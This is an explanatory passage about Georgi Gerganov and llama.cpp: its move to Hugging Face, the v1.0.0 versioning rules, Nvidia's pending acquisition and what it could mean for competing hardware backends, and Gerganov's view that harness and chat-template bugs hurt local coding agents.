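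A standard file that runs on many kinds of hardware was also useful to people building applications. Willison observed in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026) that Gerganov's project concentrated on the underlying program and for years left easy installation and attractive interfaces mostly to others, such as Ollama and LM Studio. Willison, an enthusiast from the first night, thinks it is "hard to overstate" Gerganov's effect on local models, because Meta's original LLaMA code required Nvidia hardware and llama.cpp let the models run on a much wider range of computers.

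## How did a hobby become a company, and where does he work now?

As of December 2026, Gerganov is an engineer at Hugging Face. He joined in February with the team from ggml.ai, the company he had founded in 2023. In September, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. In March 2023, Gerganov still had a day job and hoped other people would take over much of the work on whisper.cpp and llama.cpp.

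By 27 March Gerganov had joined the two programs into a voice assistant that worked entirely offline, as Willison noted at the time. whisper.cpp turned the user's speech into text, LLaMA wrote a reply, and a command built into macOS read it aloud. Four days later Willison noted that Gerganov had added support for Cerebras-GPT to ggml. Cerebras-GPT's Apache 2 licence permits commercial use, which LLaMA's terms did not.

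### A company for a free library

Gerganov wrote on his sponsorship page that the project had grown and that he had founded a company, ggml.ai, to support it. The pre-seed money, the first and usually smallest investment in a start-up, reportedly came from Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross. Gerganov does not mention investors on the sponsorship page.

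He set up the page because many people had asked to support his work, but he wrote that he would be "much happier" if they sponsored other contributors to ggml and related projects instead. He expected to spend any money he did receive on new Apple computers.

A copy of the page from May 2024 lists 58,489 GitHub stars for llama.cpp, 31,849 for whisper.cpp and 9,895 for ggml. In March 2023 he had considered Whisper much more useful than language models, but llama.cpp, his language-model program, now had almost twice as many stars as whisper.cpp. ggml, the library underneath both, had far fewer, probably because most people never use it directly.

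Other developers were packaging his work for a wider public. In August 2024 Justine Tunney's llamafile project released whisperfile, which put whisper.cpp into a single file that runs on several operating systems. Willison tried it on a recording of 10 minutes 41 seconds, which the smallest Whisper model transcribed in 11 seconds. The medium model, apparently on the same recording, took 1 minute 49 seconds on his MacBook's CPU and 1 minute 8 seconds with its GPU.

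### The move to Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 20 February 2026 that Gerganov and his team were joining. Hugging Face already employed two of llama.cpp's core contributors, named as Son and Alek in its *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), and the two companies had worked together for some time. It told llama.cpp's users to expect "not much" change. The team would still spend all its time maintaining llama.cpp, keep control of the technical direction, and keep the projects open source.

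An employer can later change how much autonomy it gives a team. The open-source licence protects users better, because anyone who dislikes the project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately, as Kawrakow has done with his fork. A fork still needs people with the time and skill to maintain it, and many of those people now work for Hugging Face.

Hugging Face wanted llama.cpp because it complements the company's best-known software, a Python library called transformers. When a company releases an open-weight model, it usually also publishes code in transformers that defines exactly which calculations the model performs. Someone then has to rewrite those calculations for ggml before llama.cpp can run the model. It is easy to make mistakes at this stage, as Gerganov did with LLaMA's rotations on the first night of llama.cpp.

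The joint announcement, which Willison quoted at length, listed two goals. One was "single-click" integration between transformers and ggml, so that llama.cpp could support more models and reproduce them more reliably. The other was to make ggml-based software easier for casual users to install and run.

Willison was optimistic about both. He considered Hugging Face a good steward of transformers, which most new language models already used, and thought closer integration could lead to models that work with ggml on the day they are released. Hugging Face created transformers itself, and looking after a project with its own founder and established practices is somewhat different, but the company's record with transformers was still the most relevant evidence available to him.

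The first goal is partly met. In September 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) announced that transformers could run GGUF files efficiently. A Python programmer can now pick a quantized model that fits a laptop's memory and load it with the usual transformers command. But Willison was mainly hoping that new models in transformers would run in llama.cpp without anyone having to rewrite them.

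The project has also made progress on the second goal. In 2025 it released LlamaBarn, a small Mac app for running local models. By August 2026 llama.cpp had an official website where users could copy a one-line command to install the program, which they had to compile themselves in March 2023.

The website also showed 123,500 GitHub stars for llama.cpp, more than twice the number in May 2024. Stars are a poor measure of use, because many people run llama.cpp inside another program. Sun lists Ollama, LM Studio and Jan among the applications llama.cpp powers, and their users may never have visited its GitHub page.

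### Version 1.0.0

On 13 November 2026 the team released version 1.0.0 of both llama.cpp and ggml. Bevenius (2026) announced the release with Gerganov and a third colleague in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. The team's main promise is to raise the first part of the version number whenever an update to either library is incompatible with applications built on the previous version, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). Developers should therefore be able to move from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 safely, but may have to change something when moving to 2.0.0.

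The promise covers two kinds of compatibility. An update breaks the first if a developer has to rewrite part of an application, for example because a function was renamed. It breaks the second if the code is still correct but the compiled application no longer works.

As an example of the second kind of break, suppose the library stores a tensor's type in bytes 0 to 3 of a record and its number of rows in bytes 4 to 7. A compiled application reads the number of rows starting at byte 4. If a new version of the library inserts another 4-byte number between the two, the number of rows moves to byte 8. The old application still reads from byte 4, so it uses the new number as the number of rows and crashes or produces nonsense. Recompiling the application fixes the problem without changing its code, but a user who has only the compiled application can't do that.

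This is a big change for a project whose early updates broke users' model files. ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* also lists the removal of functions the developers had already marked as outdated, and of an older masking operation. The first llama.cpp used that operation to stop each token from drawing on the tokens after it.

On 4 December, Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) reported a version that supports several new models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B and Amazon-FMR, uses ggml 1.2.0, and changes some of the functions that applications call. Under the new rules, applications built for 1.0.0 should still work because both version numbers still begin with 1.

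llama.cpp now supports more than 150 variants of model architecture, by the team's count in EconoTimes. It also supports all the mainstream methods of *speculative decoding*, which reduce the memory bottleneck that limits local models. In the most familiar version, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The large model has to read its weights from memory only once to do this, so checking four tokens takes little longer than generating one. If the first three of four guesses are right, the large model keeps them and replaces the fourth with its own choice. It has then produced four tokens for roughly the price of one, plus the time the small model spent guessing. When the guesses are mostly wrong, the method saves little or nothing.

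Supporting so many models and types of hardware requires a lot of testing, since a change that speeds up the code on one chip can break it on another. The team is putting more resources into automated tests, and some of the extra capacity comes from two Hugging Face services, Buckets and Jobs. It is also adding machines to check changes on all the major hardware platforms. The added capacity is a practical benefit of joining a larger company, but it also makes the project more dependent on its owner.

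### Why Nvidia's purchase matters

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The figure is probably a joke, because Hugging Face is named after an emoji whose number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, is 129,303.

Gerganov works for Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, but the deal has not closed. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), an Inside the Suits page that tracks the promises made about the deal, gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. The US Justice Department has asked how the purchase could affect rivals in AI, according to a Reuters report summarized by EconoTimes, and CNBC has separately confirmed an inquiry.

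*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reported that Hugging Face has gained more than 18 million users since 2016. Fortune (2026) noted in late August, before the companies confirmed the deal, that people who download a model usually run it on Nvidia's GPUs. It argued that owning Hugging Face would help Nvidia defend its dominant position as large technology companies design their own chips.

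llama.cpp complicates this picture because it makes other companies' chips more useful. Gerganov wrote it for a MacBook, and its website now lists hardware from Apple, AMD and Intel alongside Nvidia's. People who can run a good model on a computer they already own have less reason to buy an Nvidia card or rent one in a data centre.

Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing support for any of these chips. For each kind of hardware, ggml has a *backend*, separate code that performs operations such as matrix multiplication. New models and quantization formats often need new code in several backends. If the Nvidia code were always ready on the day a model came out and the AMD code arrived three months later, llama.cpp would still support both, but anyone who wanted the newest models would have a reason to buy Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) called the possibility of such subtle influence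 the big debate in the AI industry after the announcement.

Rival chipmakers have some protection. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel provide hardware support for the project, according to EconoTimes. Developers can also compile each backend separately and load it while an application is running, so AMD could in principle distribute its own improved backend. But changes to the main version need the maintainers' approval, and after the sale Nvidia would be paying many of the maintainers.

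Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that developers would not have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, and that the platform would continue to support chips from several makers. In a filing with the US securities regulator on the same day, Nvidia committed to keeping Hugging Face open, letting users upload and download whichever models they choose, and continuing to support other chipmakers, according to Inside the Suits.

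That list omits the pledge that Nvidia's hardware will not be compulsory. Huang made the pledge on his personal social media account, according to Inside the Suits, and also in the announcement on Nvidia's corporate blog. Because the company published it too, the pledge may still stand even if Huang resigned from Nvidia on 11 November, as Inside the Suits reports.

A bigger weakness is that the promises are about the Hugging Face platform, and Huang's announcement does not mention llama.cpp or ggml. Nvidia could keep its promise to let everyone upload and download models for AMD chips while its new employees spent most of their time on the Nvidia backend.

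Gerganov welcomed the deal in a post, calling it "quite exciting" to be part of the journey and describing Nvidia as an active supporter of llama.cpp. He wrote that for more than a year its engineers had contributed code, worked with the community and provided hardware for development and testing. He is well placed to know this, but he can hardly be neutral about a company that is buying his employer. Nvidia's past help is also weak evidence of what it will do for its competitors' chips once it is in charge.

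Work for those competitors has continued since the announcement. On 26 November, *Introducing the llama.cpp benchmark dashboard for AMD Ryzen and Radeon* (angt, 2026) presented a public page that tracks llama.cpp's speed on AMD's processors and graphics cards. The page measures how quickly the program reads a prompt, which depends mostly on a chip's computing power, and how quickly it generates text, which depends mostly on memory speed. If the team keeps the page up to date after the sale, outsiders will be able to see whether performance on AMD hardware stops improving. A similar page for Nvidia hardware would help them see whether performance there is improving much faster than on AMD's.

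### His views on local models

Huang has presented open-weight models as a way to spread access to AI across companies, institutions and countries. The 2026 comments by Gerganov that Willison has collected are more practical. In March, Gerganov explained why people often get poor results when they use local models in *coding agents*, programs in which a language model completes programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands.

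He wrote that most of the problems come from the software around the model. One source is the *harness*, which gives the model its instructions and carries out the commands it writes. Another is the *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers for where each message begins and ends. A model learns one such pattern in training. If the harness or the inference program puts a marker in the wrong place, the model receives text unlike its training data and its answers get worse. The user sees only the bad answers and may conclude that the model is stupid.

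He added that inference itself, which his own project handles, sometimes has bugs. Different groups develop the components, so nobody can easily fix the whole chain. He thought that what users were seeing was "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way".

Small faults add up quickly in such a chain. If a request passes through five components that each handle 95 percent of requests correctly, and their errors are independent, all five will handle it correctly only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent of the time. An agent may send dozens of requests to complete one task, so it would run into trouble nearly every time.

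This explanation is convenient for someone who wants local models to succeed, because it puts much of the blame on faults that programmers can fix. It is also testable. If Gerganov is right, the same weights should do much better in a carefully built chain than in a careless one. If they do equally poorly in both, the model is probably the problem.

His own experience provides a little evidence for his diagnosis. In June 2026 he wrote that he had used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost daily for a month and a half and found it "very capable" for coding. At 4.5 bits per weight, its 27 billion weights would take up about 15 gigabytes. He ran it on an Apple M2 Ultra or a computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. For a harness, he used an agent called Pi with almost everything removed and a short set of instructions to match the model's style to his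 own. That left few components to go wrong. But he knows the inference program better than almost anyone, and he used the model for small, mundane tasks that he described as "nothing really impressive".

llama.cpp's website now recommends Pi as well, with a plugin from Hugging Face that finds the user's local model automatically. This puts more of the chain under the control of people who work together. The team has also begun to use language models in developing llama.cpp, while trying to preserve the quality of the code and its own understanding of how everything works.

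Gerganov wrote in June that he would probably use the model much more if he did not have to spend so much time reviewing other people's proposed changes.
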